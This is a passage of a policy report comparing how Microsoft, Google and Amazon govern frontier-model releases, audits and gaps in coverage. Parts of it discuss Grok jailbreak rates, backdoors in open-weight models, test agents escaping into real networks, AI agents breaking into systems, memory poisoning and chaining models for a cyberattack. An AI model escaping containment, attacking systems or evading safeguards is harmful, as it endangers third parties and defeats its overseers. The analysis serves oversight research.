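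For models below the thresholds, staff review the results during Amazon's launch processes. For example, the framework didn't require anyone to tell the three executives about Nova 2.0 Lite's help with planning a radiological attack, though they may have heard about it anyway.

Neither of Amazon's published evaluations found a model above a threshold, so outsiders have not yet seen Amazon use its special route for such models. Krishna and colleagues explain the evaluators' reasoning in their paper on Nova Premier. The executives decide separately, and Amazon doesn't promise to publish their reasons.

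### Google's vanished councils

Version 2.0 of Google's framework, from February 2025, named three councils as examples of the bodies that would approve the company's plan for a model that reached an alert threshold. The AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council belonged to Google DeepMind, and the Trust & Compliance Council belonged to Google. The next two versions name none of them.

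| | Version 2.0, February 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2025 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the response to an alert | Bodies "such as" the three councils | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who accepts the safeguards before release | "Appropriate corporate governance body" | "Appropriate governance function" | "Appropriate governance function" |
| Who reviews how Google applies the framework | AGI Safety Council, periodically | Unnamed governance bodies, at least yearly | Unnamed governance bodies, at least yearly |
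| Section on governance | Names the councils | None | One paragraph, no names |

The councils may still exist, and Google may simply have wanted to avoid revising the framework after every reorganisation. Version 2.0 joined their names with "and/or", so it never guaranteed that all three would be involved, but it did show that a body outside the laboratory could take part.

Google's version 3.0 dropped an approval requirement along with the names. Under version 2.0, a governance body had to approve the response plan once a model reached an alert threshold. Under version 3.0, staff still assess the model and draw up a plan, but nobody has to approve it. Explicit approval comes later, when Google wants to deploy a model that has reached a critical level. The change affects Gemini 3 Pro, which was released under version 3.0 and reached several alert thresholds.

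In version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google added a paragraph that calls its governance structure "well-established and comprehensive". The paragraph mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews, with a way to escalate problems. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI researcher's review of the new version, objects that the paragraph doesn't say who makes which decisions, how escalation works, who can block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree.

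Google partly answered this two months earlier, when it wrote in its progress report that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases". The forum may be the "governance function". Alternatively, a separate body may accept the severe risks before the forum approves the launch as a whole, in which case a model that has reached a critical level would need two approvals. If the forum does both, Google DeepMind approves its own models, unless some of the forum's members come from elsewhere in Google.

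### The AGI Futures Council

Google's progress report also describes an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board. The council considers the long-term opportunities and risks of artificial general intelligence, including how to spread the benefits, which safety and security work to put first, and what national and international standards should look like.

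Google writes that the council gives "perspectives and recommendations" to the board and the management team, and that it complements the forums that review launches. This description gives the council no power to approve or stop a model. A director who learned through the council that a new Gemini model worried the safety staff could raise the matter with the full board or with chief executive Sundar Pichai, but would have to persuade them to act.

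The council could still influence releases indirectly. If it recommended spending more on defences against model theft and the board agreed, Google DeepMind might meet its own security requirements sooner. The council also gives some directors regular contact with the subject, so they would be better prepared to question managers in a crisis. However, the managers on the council help advise the board about risks they are themselves responsible for.

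The table summarises what the companies disclose about the decision on a frontier model.

| | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Executive officers or their delegates | Launch Review forum approves releases; an unnamed function accepts severe risks | Senior leadership, if the model exceeds a threshold |
| Is the decision outside the unit that trains the model? | Probably, unless an officer delegates it to that unit | Unclear | Partly, if the security chief and lawyers take part |
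| Who can veto a release | The officers, by refusing the recommendation | Undisclosed, apart from the bodies that approve | Senior leadership; individual vetoes undisclosed |
| Board role in the frontier framework | Oversight | No explicit mention of the board | None mentioned |
| Internal audit in the frontier framework | Yes | None mentioned | None mentioned |

### Approval in the laboratory or above it

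The people who trained a model usually understand it best. They know which tests worked poorly and which surprising scores probably came from software faults. A committee higher up might see only ten pages about two months of work, and would have to trust whoever wrote those pages. The laboratory can also act faster. If a released model has a security flaw, users stay exposed until headquarters approves the corrected version.

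But the laboratory's managers also set the launch date, and evaluators who report to them may find it hard to deliver bad news in launch week. The frameworks depend on words such as "meaningful", "material" and "acceptable", which even honest people will tend to interpret leniently after spending a year on a model.

A second approval helps only if the second approver can spot what the first one missed, so access to evidence can matter more than rank. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a laboratory reviews 100 models that it ought to hold back and mistakenly approves 20. A group-level reviewer who can see the raw results and order new tests might catch 70% of these mistakes, letting 6 dangerous models through. A reviewer who sees only the laboratory's summary might catch 25%, letting 15 through.

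Giving the decision to someone more senior doesn't guarantee independence either. A group's chief executive may need the new model for the search engine, the cloud business and the next quarterly results, and may feel more pressure from a competitor's launch than the researchers do. A security chief whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch could be more independent than the chief executive, despite being more junior.

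The best compromise is probably to let the laboratory stop a release on its own, because it may notice a danger first, but to require that a named person outside the laboratory with access to the full results also approve a release. The laboratory could still ship an urgent correction by itself if the model's abilities hadn't changed materially, and explain its decision afterwards.

Microsoft's published arrangement comes closest to giving independent people a veto over releases, provided its officers don't delegate the decision to the Microsoft AI division. Amazon involves suitably independent people but doesn't explicitly give them a veto. Google discloses too little to tell whether it gives independent people a veto.

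### Internal audit and the three lines of defence

Banks and many other companies divide responsibility for risk into "three lines of defence". The first line builds and runs a product and manages its risks from day to day. The second line, made up of specialists in risk, security or compliance, sets rules and challenges the first line's decisions. The third line, internal audit, checks whether the other two do what they claim. Internal auditors are company employees, but they normally report to the board's audit committee so that a manager can't easily suppress an embarrassing finding.

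In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), the governance researcher Jonas Schuett argued that AI companies should adopt the three lines of defense model. He expected it to expose gaps in risk coverage and help boards oversee managers. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), he added that internal auditors could find ineffective safeguards, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and serve as a contact for whistleblowers.

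Schuett argues mainly from practice in other industries and doesn't measure whether audits have made AI models safer. Results in those industries have been mixed. Many banks had three lines of defence before the 2008 financial crisis and still took enormous risks, partly because the second and third lines lacked the authority or expertise to challenge profitable traders. An AI company could repeat this mistake by appointing auditors who can check that a test report exists but can't judge the quality of the test.

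Auditors shouldn't approve releases, because they would later have to examine their own decisions. They look for failures in the process. For a frontier model, an auditor could check whether the evaluators finished before the executive signed, whether that executive had the authority to sign, and whether customers received the same filters the evaluators had tested.

The number of cases affects how auditors work. Microsoft's group-wide programme handles too many products and features for auditors to examine each one in detail. Suppose 5% of such cases had skipped a required step. An auditor who picked 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one:

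1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

A company releases only a few frontier models a year, so its auditors could examine every one.

Of the three companies, only Microsoft mentions internal audit in its frontier framework. It says the framework is subject to the company's wider governance procedures, "including independent internal audit and board oversight". Microsoft doesn't say how often the auditors look at the framework or what they have found. Employees can report concerns about the framework anonymously, and Microsoft promises to protect them from retaliation.

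Google promises to assess its adherence to its framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has reason to think that adherence has slipped. Unnamed governance bodies review the results. This would serve some of the purposes of an audit, but Google doesn't say who carries out the assessment, so it may not be independent of the team that runs the framework. Amazon's section on governance doesn't mention an audit. As large listed companies, Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, both have board audit committees, and their internal auditors may well review AI even though the frontier frameworks don't mention such reviews.

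Outside evaluators can find a dangerous ability that the developer missed. Google gave the UK AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3 and obtained assessments from Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, among others. Amazon says in its submission to the OECD that it uses independent outside expertise "where appropriate". But a company could commission excellent tests and then ignore the results, and usually only an auditor with access to its internal records would notice.

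### Shareholder votes on board oversight

Investors have tried to give boards a clearer role. At Amazon's annual meeting in May 2024, a proposal to create a board committee on AI received about 10% of shareholder votes. In June 2024, a proposal to add AI to the formal duties of the Alphabet board's Audit and Compliance Committee received between 7% and 8%. Both boards had recommended voting against the proposals.

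The Alphabet result understates support among outside investors. Co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold shares that carry ten votes each, which give them just over half of the votes. If they controlled 51% and voted against the proposal, the 7.5% in favour came from the remaining 49%, so about 15% of the other votes supported it, which is still a heavy defeat.

At Microsoft, about a fifth of shareholder votes in December 2023 supported a related proposal for a report on the risks of misinformation from generative AI. Support may have been higher partly because asking for a report is a milder demand than changing a board committee's duties.

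Proposals of this kind are usually advisory, so a board can ignore one even if it wins a majority. A low vote is also hard to interpret, because some investors may have believed that the existing committees already covered AI, while others may have thought that a new committee would slow the company down. The votes came before the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents from several developers broke into other organisations' systems, so investors might well vote differently now.

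### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, US President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page commitment that includes part of what Alphabet's shareholders had rejected. The six were Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. Zuckerberg reportedly pitched the idea at a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping and then drafted the text (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

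The accord has four layers, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into systems or using them in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
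- An independent committee of the board oversees the arrangement, receives reports from the other layers and makes sure that managers correct the faults.

This closely resembles the three lines of defence, with an outside auditor added. The second layer could be a compliance team, if it reports to managers, or internal audit, if it reports directly to the board committee. Reporting to the committee would be safer, since managers might soften the findings before the directors saw them.

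The committee's task is oversight, and the accord doesn't require it to approve each model, so Google could set up all four layers and still leave release decisions with Google DeepMind. But a committee that learned of an unfixed fault could demand action from Pichai, and directors who ignored a written warning would find it hard to defend themselves.

Google would probably need a committee of Alphabet's board, because Google is a subsidiary and its outside directors sit on the parent company's board. The AGI Futures Council wouldn't qualify in its present form because it includes senior managers, so it isn't an independent board committee. Alphabet could create a new committee or use its audit committee, which would be close to what the shareholders proposed in 2024.

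The commitments are weak in other respects. Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices* reported that the accord set no penalties and, when the executives signed it, no deadline. It also doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and agree with it on what to examine. An auditor that hopes to keep a wealthy client may go easy on it. Financial auditors face the same temptation, but they work under detailed rules and a regulator. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the text leaves open whether its measures could become law.

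Trump then announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", on 4 October to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027.

Deadlines for the companies came on 3 December, when officials met representatives of the signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates that the White House announced:

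| Commitment | Date |
|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 |
| Have minimum standards for internal controls | 31 January 2027 |
| "Aim to have" an independent board committee meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The wording is weakest for the board committee, the layer furthest from the people who build the models. Under the December timetable, an external auditor hired on the last permitted day would have only a month before the committee's first meeting to study a company's controls and report on them. The directors might then have to rely mostly on what the managers told them.

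Microsoft and Amazon aren't bound by these dates. Microsoft says its framework already has internal audit and board oversight, so to meet the accord it would mainly have to add an external auditor and give the accord's duties to a committee of independent directors. Amazon's written framework would need more changes, because it gives the final decision to senior leadership and doesn't mention anyone above them.

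## Models and activities that neither set of rules fully covers

When a frontier framework leaves something out, the company can usually reply that its group-wide rules cover it. Microsoft makes this point most directly, writing in its framework that assessing models is necessary but not sufficient, and that its wider AI governance programme applies to every model and system it develops and deploys. Google and Amazon also link their frameworks to wider safety practices.

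Microsoft's wider responsible AI programme handles risks that the company doesn't track under its frontier framework because they "do not threaten national security" or endanger the public on a large scale. This covers milder risks from any model, but Microsoft doesn't say who assesses severe risks from a model or product that never enters the frontier process. This gap could affect other companies' models, research releases, previews, tests, internal use, and applications that are more dangerous than the models inside them.

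### Other companies' models on Azure and Bedrock

Microsoft and Amazon sell both their own models and other developers' models through their cloud services. Microsoft says its framework governs "first party" development, meaning its own, and applies it to another company's model only after substantial fine-tuning. Amazon's framework covers only models that Amazon develops. The original developer of a model may have a frontier framework, but the cloud company that runs the model doesn't have to apply its own.

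Only the group-wide review remains, and Microsoft's treatment of Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how far such a review can go. Microsoft's *Announcing Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini on Azure AI Foundry* (2025), dated 19 May, announced a free two-week preview of Grok 3. Microsoft was more careful with Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July, days after the Grok chatbot had posted a series of pro-Hitler messages on X. Dataconomy's *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (2025), which relays earlier press reports, describes a month of red teaming in July. Microsoft usually offers OpenAI's new models as soon as they come out, but it planned only a private preview of Grok 4.

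One unnamed source called some of the first red-team reports "very ugly", but that gives little detail about what the testers found, and Microsoft's published findings are better evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials* says the company later opened Grok 4 to all its Azure customers. Microsoft's *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry* says the company had worked with xAI for a month, tested the model for safety and compliance, and turned on a content filter by default.

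Even so, Microsoft warned customers in its online catalogue that Grok 4 had done worse in its safety tests than comparable models. It has attached similar warnings to later versions. Several of these warnings mention jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

| Model | Microsoft's published finding | Safeguards and advice |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | "Less aligned" than other models sold the same way, with more harmful content and lower jailbreak scores | Content filter on by default; customers should run their own tests |
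| Grok 4.1 | Same finding | A safety prompt that customers can't switch off |
| Grok 4.2 | Repeats the finding for Grok 4.1 | Repeats the terms for Grok 4.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | "Less safe" than other models, with significantly more successful jailbreaks | Customers must use safety messages and a content filter |

Microsoft's catalogue entry *Grok 4.2 Reasoning* describes the company's evaluation of Grok 4.1, so a customer can't tell whether Microsoft tested the version on sale. In *grok-4.3*, Microsoft acknowledges that the safeguards it requires "will probably not mitigate all the risks", but it still offers the model as a preview.

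The Grok case shows that Microsoft's reviewers can delay a release, attach conditions to it and publish an embarrassing result about a supplier. However, their published findings concern jailbreaks and content such as hate, violence, sexual material and the glorification of self-harm, and include no rating for weapons or cyberattacks. On those subjects, Microsoft's entry for Grok 4.2 repeats xAI's account of its own tests. If Grok 4.3 were one of Microsoft's own frontier models, Microsoft could release it only after reducing each severe risk it assesses to a rating of low or medium. Microsoft may have tested Grok privately for such risks, but its framework doesn't require those tests.

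Weak resistance to jailbreaks matters for severe risks too, because developers rely on refusals to keep dangerous knowledge from attackers. Suppose one model withstands 99% of jailbreak attempts and another withstands 90%. An attacker makes ten attempts, each with an independent chance of success:

- chance of at least one success against the first model: 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%
- chance of at least one success against the second: 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

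There is a reasonable case for leaving the severe-risk tests to the supplier, who knows how it trained the model and can correct it. If every cloud company repeated the tests, each would also need its own weapons specialists. A candid warning lets a business decide whether a model suits its purpose, but this is a reason to rely on the supplier only when the customer bears the risk. A bank warned that a chatbot insults people can protect itself by choosing another model. The potential victims of a biological weapon never see the warning, and a malicious customer might choose the model because of it.

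The main difficulty on Bedrock is a lack of information about how customers use the models. Amazon doesn't store customers' prompts there, and it told the OECD that it doesn't share them with its Bedrock partners, who presumably include the companies whose models it sells. A developer whose own framework relies on spotting suspicious use would therefore be unable to read the conversations, and Amazon couldn't search past ones for it. Amazon does use automated detection and filters, but it describes them in a report that concentrates on its own Nova models.

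A company's rules cover another developer's model more fully when the company builds that model into its own product. Microsoft must still review a Copilot feature as an application when it runs on an OpenAI or Anthropic model. Coverage is weakest for models offered on their own in the catalogue, which customers can connect to tools and data that Microsoft has never seen.

### Models released by research groups

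Researchers often publish a model so that other scientists can study it and build on it. Many of these models are small, so the frontier frameworks seldom apply to them. In its 2026 transparency report, Microsoft mentions Fara-7B, an "ultra-compact" model that operates a computer on a user's behalf. Microsoft Research announced it and released its weights. If the name means that it has seven billion parameters, and if its training had used as many as 15 trillion tokens, the total would have been:

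6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP

That is about 6% of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The group-wide Standard still applies, and Microsoft presents Fara-7B as a case study in how its teams assess their products. A research label therefore doesn't exempt a model from review at Microsoft, and this release is evidence that the group-wide programme works as the company claims.

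The remaining weakness is that a company can't take back weights it has published. If Microsoft finds that it forgot to test a model on its own servers, it can switch the service off and do the test. If it has released the weights, it can still test the model, but it can't add a filter to the copies other people already have or monitor how they use them. Anyone can also fine-tune the model from the day it is released.

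An open release therefore needs stricter checks beforehand than a hosted one. Microsoft's published examples of scenarios with extra requirements don't include open weights, though the unpublished text of its new Standard may cover them. Microsoft's AI Red Team has worked on ways to detect backdoors in open-weight models, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Researchers who build on someone else's model could pass on a backdoor without knowing it.

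Google's definition of a frontier model includes only general models, which creates a different problem for research releases. A specialised model that designs proteins would fall outside the definition even if it were extremely good at designing harmful ones. Google could still choose to test it, but someone would first have to notice the danger. The researchers who built the model would be best placed to notice it, but they would also be the most eager to publish.

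### Previews and experimental releases

A preview is an early version that a company releases to get feedback. A private preview is for selected customers, while almost anyone may be able to join a public one. Neither label is a good guide to the danger, because a model with a million preview users can do more harm than a finished product with a thousand.

Previews can make a release safer because the company can watch how the model behaves in practice and correct it before general release. Microsoft took this approach with Copilot Health, which answers medical questions using a person's health records and data from wearable devices. The Office of Responsible AI worked with the product team on a sensitive-use review. Members of the public and more than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries took part in the human evaluations. Microsoft then opened the service to selected adults in the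 United States in May 2026.

Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings, also had a sensitive-use review because it can act for the user. Microsoft offered it through an early-access programme in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June. Both products are evidence that teams do not use the word "preview" to avoid the group-wide rules.

Grok 4.3 is a less reassuring example, because Microsoft tells customers to run their own evaluations before they use the preview in production. Customers therefore have to do much of the remaining testing, although they know less about the model than xAI and Microsoft do. A five-person software company probably has no team for this work, though a large bank may.

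Microsoft has promised to publish a risk rating for each frontier model but sets no deadline tied to the model's first release. MAI-Thinking-1 went first to selected customers, then into broader testing, and reached public preview in August 2026. The framework would allow Microsoft to publish a rating at any of these stages or after all of them. If the rating came only with general release, outsiders couldn't question it while people were starting to use the preview.

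Google published its frontier safety report on Gemini 3 at launch, so readers could compare the company's conclusions with the model from the beginning. That is good practice, but one example doesn't establish a rule for every experimental version. A strict rule would be difficult because developers may change an experimental model every week, and a long report would soon be out of date. A company could instead publish a short, dated summary before the first public access and the full report later. The summary would need to identify the version tested, which Microsoft's catalogue entry for Grok 4.2 doesn't do clearly.

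### Testing and internal use

Testing a model can itself create risk, though the frontier frameworks treat tests mainly as a way to measure it. A model may be most dangerous during pre-release testing, when evaluators are trying to draw out everything it can do and the developer has not yet added the safeguards it will have at release.

To test whether an agent can break into a company's network, evaluators may build an imitation network and tell the agent to attack it. If someone misconfigures the connection and the agent reaches the real internet, it may attack a real company while following its instructions exactly. The attack could harm that company even if the model is below the capability threshold. Given the break-ins by AI agents in 2026, containment during tests should have its own rules.

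The companies' existing rules cover parts of this problem. Google limits internal uses that could enable severe harm, but these limits depend on the level a model has reached, which evaluators may still be trying to establish. Amazon told the OECD that it tests frontier models in secure computing environments with controlled access. Microsoft acknowledges in its transparency report that agents can increase the risk of losing effective control, and that guardrails and monitoring matter both during testing before release and after release. None of these statements specifies what an evaluator must do before connecting an agent to a live network, or who can stop the test.

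Microsoft's framework doesn't fully divide responsibility between the company and its outside evaluators. Over the past year, Microsoft has worked with ten firms that specialise in AI risk and red teaming, and with eight other firms and government institutes with expertise in biological, chemical or cyber weapons. It sometimes gives outside evaluators access to a model through an API (a connection between programs) and sometimes asks them to review tests its own staff have run. The framework requires evaluators to meet "relevant security standards", but doesn't specify whether Microsoft or the evaluator must check the test network, or which of them must warn a third party if an agent escapes.

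More evaluators bring more expertise, but they also create more places where a mistake can happen. If 18 organisations each had a 1% chance in a given year of connecting a test to the wrong network, the chance of at least one such mistake would be:

1 − 0.99¹⁸ ≈ 17%

The 1% figure is invented, and some evaluators only review documents or ask a model questions, which involves little of this risk. But the calculation shows why a company can't leave containment entirely to each contractor's judgement. The company could require every outside firm to prove that its test network is isolated, and could keep the ability to cut off access itself. Keeping that ability should often be practical, since many models run on the company's own servers during such tests.

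The group-wide rules may help with ordinary internal use. For example, a Microsoft team that adopts another company's AI application must follow the Deployer Chapter. But an evaluator isn't deploying a product in the usual sense, and a reviewer who asks about the intended users may conclude there are none. The people at risk are outside the company and have no connection with the test.

### Severe risk from applications and groups of agents

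An application can be more dangerous than the model inside it because it may give the model private data, memory, control of a computer or help from other models. Microsoft writes in its transparency report that assessments of individual models are less effective at catching problems that emerge when systems interact. Its capability thresholds still describe what "the model" can do.

Suppose a cyberattack has five stages, and an attacker must complete all of them. Model A succeeds 90% of the time at each of the first three stages and 20% of the time at each of the last two. Model B is weak at the first three, with a 20% success rate, and strong at the last two, with 90%. If the stages are independent, the chances of completing the attack are:

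- model A alone: 0.9³ × 0.2² ≈ 3%
- model B alone: 0.2³ × 0.9² ≈ 0.6%
- A for the first three stages and B for the last two: 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

Evaluators who tested each model separately could reasonably rate both as safe. Running ten copies of model A together might not reveal the problem either, because every copy would struggle with the same two stages.

Microsoft's evaluators partly answer this objection, since they may test a model together with tools and other agents and also consider safeguards in the surrounding system. But they can't test a model with every tool or agent it might later be combined with. Microsoft Defender, a security product, already includes a scanning system that coordinates several models. Such a system can be very useful for defence, and it may have abilities that no rating of a single model would reveal.

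In December 2025, according to Google's progress report, its researchers examined a more distant version of the same problem, a hypothetical future in which general intelligence emerges from a network of specialised agents, none of which has it alone. They recommended controlled markets for agents, "circuit breakers" that interrupt a failing system, and oversight of the agents' collective behaviour. These are research proposals, not conditions for releasing Gemini. They would also require companies to cooperate, because a customer could run one agent on Azure and another on Bedrock, and neither Microsoft nor Amazon would be able to see the whole system.

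A fault in Microsoft's Copilot shows how a risk can arise outside the model. External researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to read files without leaving a trace in the central audit log, which administrators use to see who has opened what. Another logging system had captured the activity. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security logs, found no evidence that the fault had harmed customers, and fixed it. A test of the model's knowledge of hacking would have missed the fault, because it was in the logging. The case doesn't involve the mass harm that frontier frameworks address, but an attacker who wanted to cause such harm would value being able to read files without appearing in the audit log.

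Microsoft's group-wide programme has begun to cover these risks. Its engineers now use a threat-modelling method designed for agents to work out in advance how an attacker might abuse a system. The method covers misuse of tools, agents that gain excessive permissions, false information planted in an agent's memory, and interference between agents. More than 3,000 engineers joined workshops on it. Microsoft has also built controls that let administrators require approval for an action or block an agent. In Copilot Cowork, users must approve sensitive actions, and the agent can't open anything its user couldn't.

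These measures mainly protect the customer. They are less useful when the customer is the attacker, since a criminal will approve every step. Microsoft hasn't yet set a model threshold for manipulation and points out that the risk often depends on the application. At the application level, it prohibits customers from using its generative AI services to manipulate people or cause harm. This gives Microsoft grounds to cut off a customer who breaks the rule, but only after someone detects the violation.

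### Whether group-wide reviewers can catch what is left

Group-wide reviewers can fill these gaps only if they can recognise a severe risk, get the information they need to assess it and act on what they find.

Microsoft has considerable central expertise. Its AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, and the company has added tests of biology research and agents to its internal benchmarking platform. It can also call on the outside weapons specialists. But even if each red-team operation had covered a different generative AI submission, the team would have reached only about 4% of the nearly 2,500 submitted in the year to June 2026. The periods don't match exactly, and most of the products surely didn't need red-teaming. However, the first person to review a case will normally be a developer or a responsible AI champion, who may know very little about nerve agents even if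 they know a lot about fairness.

Automated tests can't fully replace specialists. Microsoft told the OECD in 2025 that many widely used benchmarks don't translate well to real-world settings, and that benchmarks advance more slowly than the systems they measure. A product might pass every standard test and still have a dangerous combination of tools.

Information is scarcest for models developed by other companies. According to Microsoft's entry for Grok 4.2, xAI hasn't supplied the model's architecture or training time, and there is no public summary of the training data. Reviewers may have received more in confidence. For Microsoft's own frontier models, its framework provides for application developers to receive the model test results, so a reviewer can ask whether a new tool supplies the one ability that the model lacked.

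The reviewers' power to attach conditions to a release is better documented than their power to refuse one. Microsoft imposed a safety prompt on Grok 4.1 that customers can't disable, which reviewers without authority could hardly have achieved. But it later offered Grok 4.3 despite finding it less safe than the alternatives. Microsoft writes in its framework that mitigations under the wider programme bring a model's overall risk to "an appropriate level", but the programme's published descriptions don't set a maximum comparable to the frontier framework's requirement that risk be low or medium.

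Google and Amazon disclose too little for a similar check. Google says that experts review its AI launches for a wide array of risks, but it doesn't say whether those experts can call in the people who run the frontier tests. At Amazon, members of the Nova responsible AI team wrote the frontier evaluations, so at least some of the expertise is shared. It's unclear whether that team sees products built elsewhere in the company, or models that Amazon only resells.

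Microsoft's claim that its wider programme catches the rest is therefore credible for harmful content and for many faults in its own applications, but much weaker for severe misuse of someone else's model or of a combination of models. It would help if reviewers in every group-wide review asked whether the product, with its tools and data, might contribute to one of the harms in the frontier framework, and referred any such case to the frontier evaluators, regardless of who built the model. If 2% of Microsoft's yearly submissions led to a referral, the evaluators would have about 50 extra cases a year, roughly half the number of operations the AI Red Team carried out in 2025. That would be a heavy but manageable workload, and most of the cases could probably be closed after a short first look.

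## Recorded disputes between an AI lab and the rest of its group

Companies seldom publish their internal disagreements, and only two such disputes have much of a public record. In one, Google DeepMind staff opposed the military use of their work. In the other, a Microsoft product team tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on the public before a shared safety board had approved it. These disputes are the best available evidence of which commitments companies keep when doing so becomes difficult, although neither is directly a conflict between a group-wide standard and a frontier framework.

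### DeepMind's terms of sale

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million, according to *DeepMind and Google*, an article about the contest for control of the laboratory. The founders reportedly secured promises that Google would keep DeepMind's technology out of military use and create an ethics board. Within days of the sale, Hustad mentioned the ethics board in *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*.

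The terms of the military promise are less clear. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at the laboratory until he resigned in June 2026, calls it explicit in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), but he joined long after the sale. Google hasn't published the sale agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether the promise was a binding term or a verbal assurance, or whether it had an end date. It is also unclear whether the promise would cover Gemini, which Google developed years later.

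There is almost no record of the ethics board's work. The Guardian repeatedly asked DeepMind and Google about the board and received one answer on the record, in January 2016. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive at the time, said that the board had convened and was "progressing very well", but that its discussions were confidential. A timeline by Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher who has since resigned, is reproduced in *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*. It lists one informal meeting in 2015, after which the board effectively lapsed. Both accounts could be literally true if Hassabis meant that meeting.

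### The failed bid for autonomy

DeepMind's founders also tried to change the laboratory's legal status. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind had spent years negotiating for a more independent structure and that Google had ended the talks. Turner, relying on a published account of the negotiations, writes that Hassabis wanted a semi-independent board and that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, refused.

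This is the clearest recorded case of a parent company turning down its own laboratory. Google and DeepMind disagreed about who should make the rules, and Google could decide alone because it owned DeepMind.

Hassabis afterwards chose to rely on his relationship with Google's managers, which he described as moving his energy from "trustless negotiation" to "creating real trust". He doubted that a governance board would do the right thing under pressure. Turner replies that an executive faces the same pressure, with less transparency and with shares and friendships at stake. Hassabis has a point, since a board can be badly informed or too timid to act. But a board with defined powers would at least have had to decide on military work, whereas an executive can object in a private meeting, lose the argument and leave no record.

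### The weapons limits of 2018

Google's staff had more success than the laboratory's founders. *Incredibly Ashamed* (IBTimes UK, 2026) recounts that about 4,000 employees signed a petition in 2018 against Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-footage contract, and Google abandoned the project. The AI Principles that followed ruled out weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. According to Turner, the principles led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract the same year.

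In 2018, DeepMind and its co-founders signed a public pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist, signed it too.

DeepMind and the rest of Google now had compatible limits on weapons, but these were narrower than the reported condition of sale. A system that plans repairs for fighter jets, for example, has a military use but isn't a weapon and doesn't choose targets. Google could also amend its Principles without DeepMind's consent. It removed the exclusions for weapons and surveillance in February 2025, and Hassabis co-wrote the announcement.

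In May 2024, while the older limits were still in force, nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end its contracts with military organisations, TIME reported that August. They were particularly concerned about Project Nimbus, under which Google sells cloud services to Israel. They also asked for an investigation and a new governance body to keep their technology away from military customers.

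Google kept the contract, replying that its cloud customers had to follow its terms and that Nimbus wasn't directed at military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, instead describes Nimbus as supplying advanced AI tools to Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers.

### Google's Pentagon contracts

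In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a Gemini-based platform for all its personnel. In March 2026 Google supplied Gemini agents to the department's workforce of three million for unclassified work, according to IBTimes UK.

Google then agreed in late April to let the Pentagon use its models on classified work for "any lawful government purpose". The public knows the terms mainly through The Information, a news site that cited a person familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* summarises them:

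- The models are "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.
- Google has no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions.
- Google will help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

IBTimes UK writes that the contract bars the uses in the first clause, but lawyers read it as much weaker. Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* quotes the wording more fully, saying the models "should not be used for" these purposes. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI argues that "should not", unlike "shall not", creates no enforceable obligation. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center adds that "appropriate human oversight" needn't mean that a person intervenes between target identification and the order to fire.

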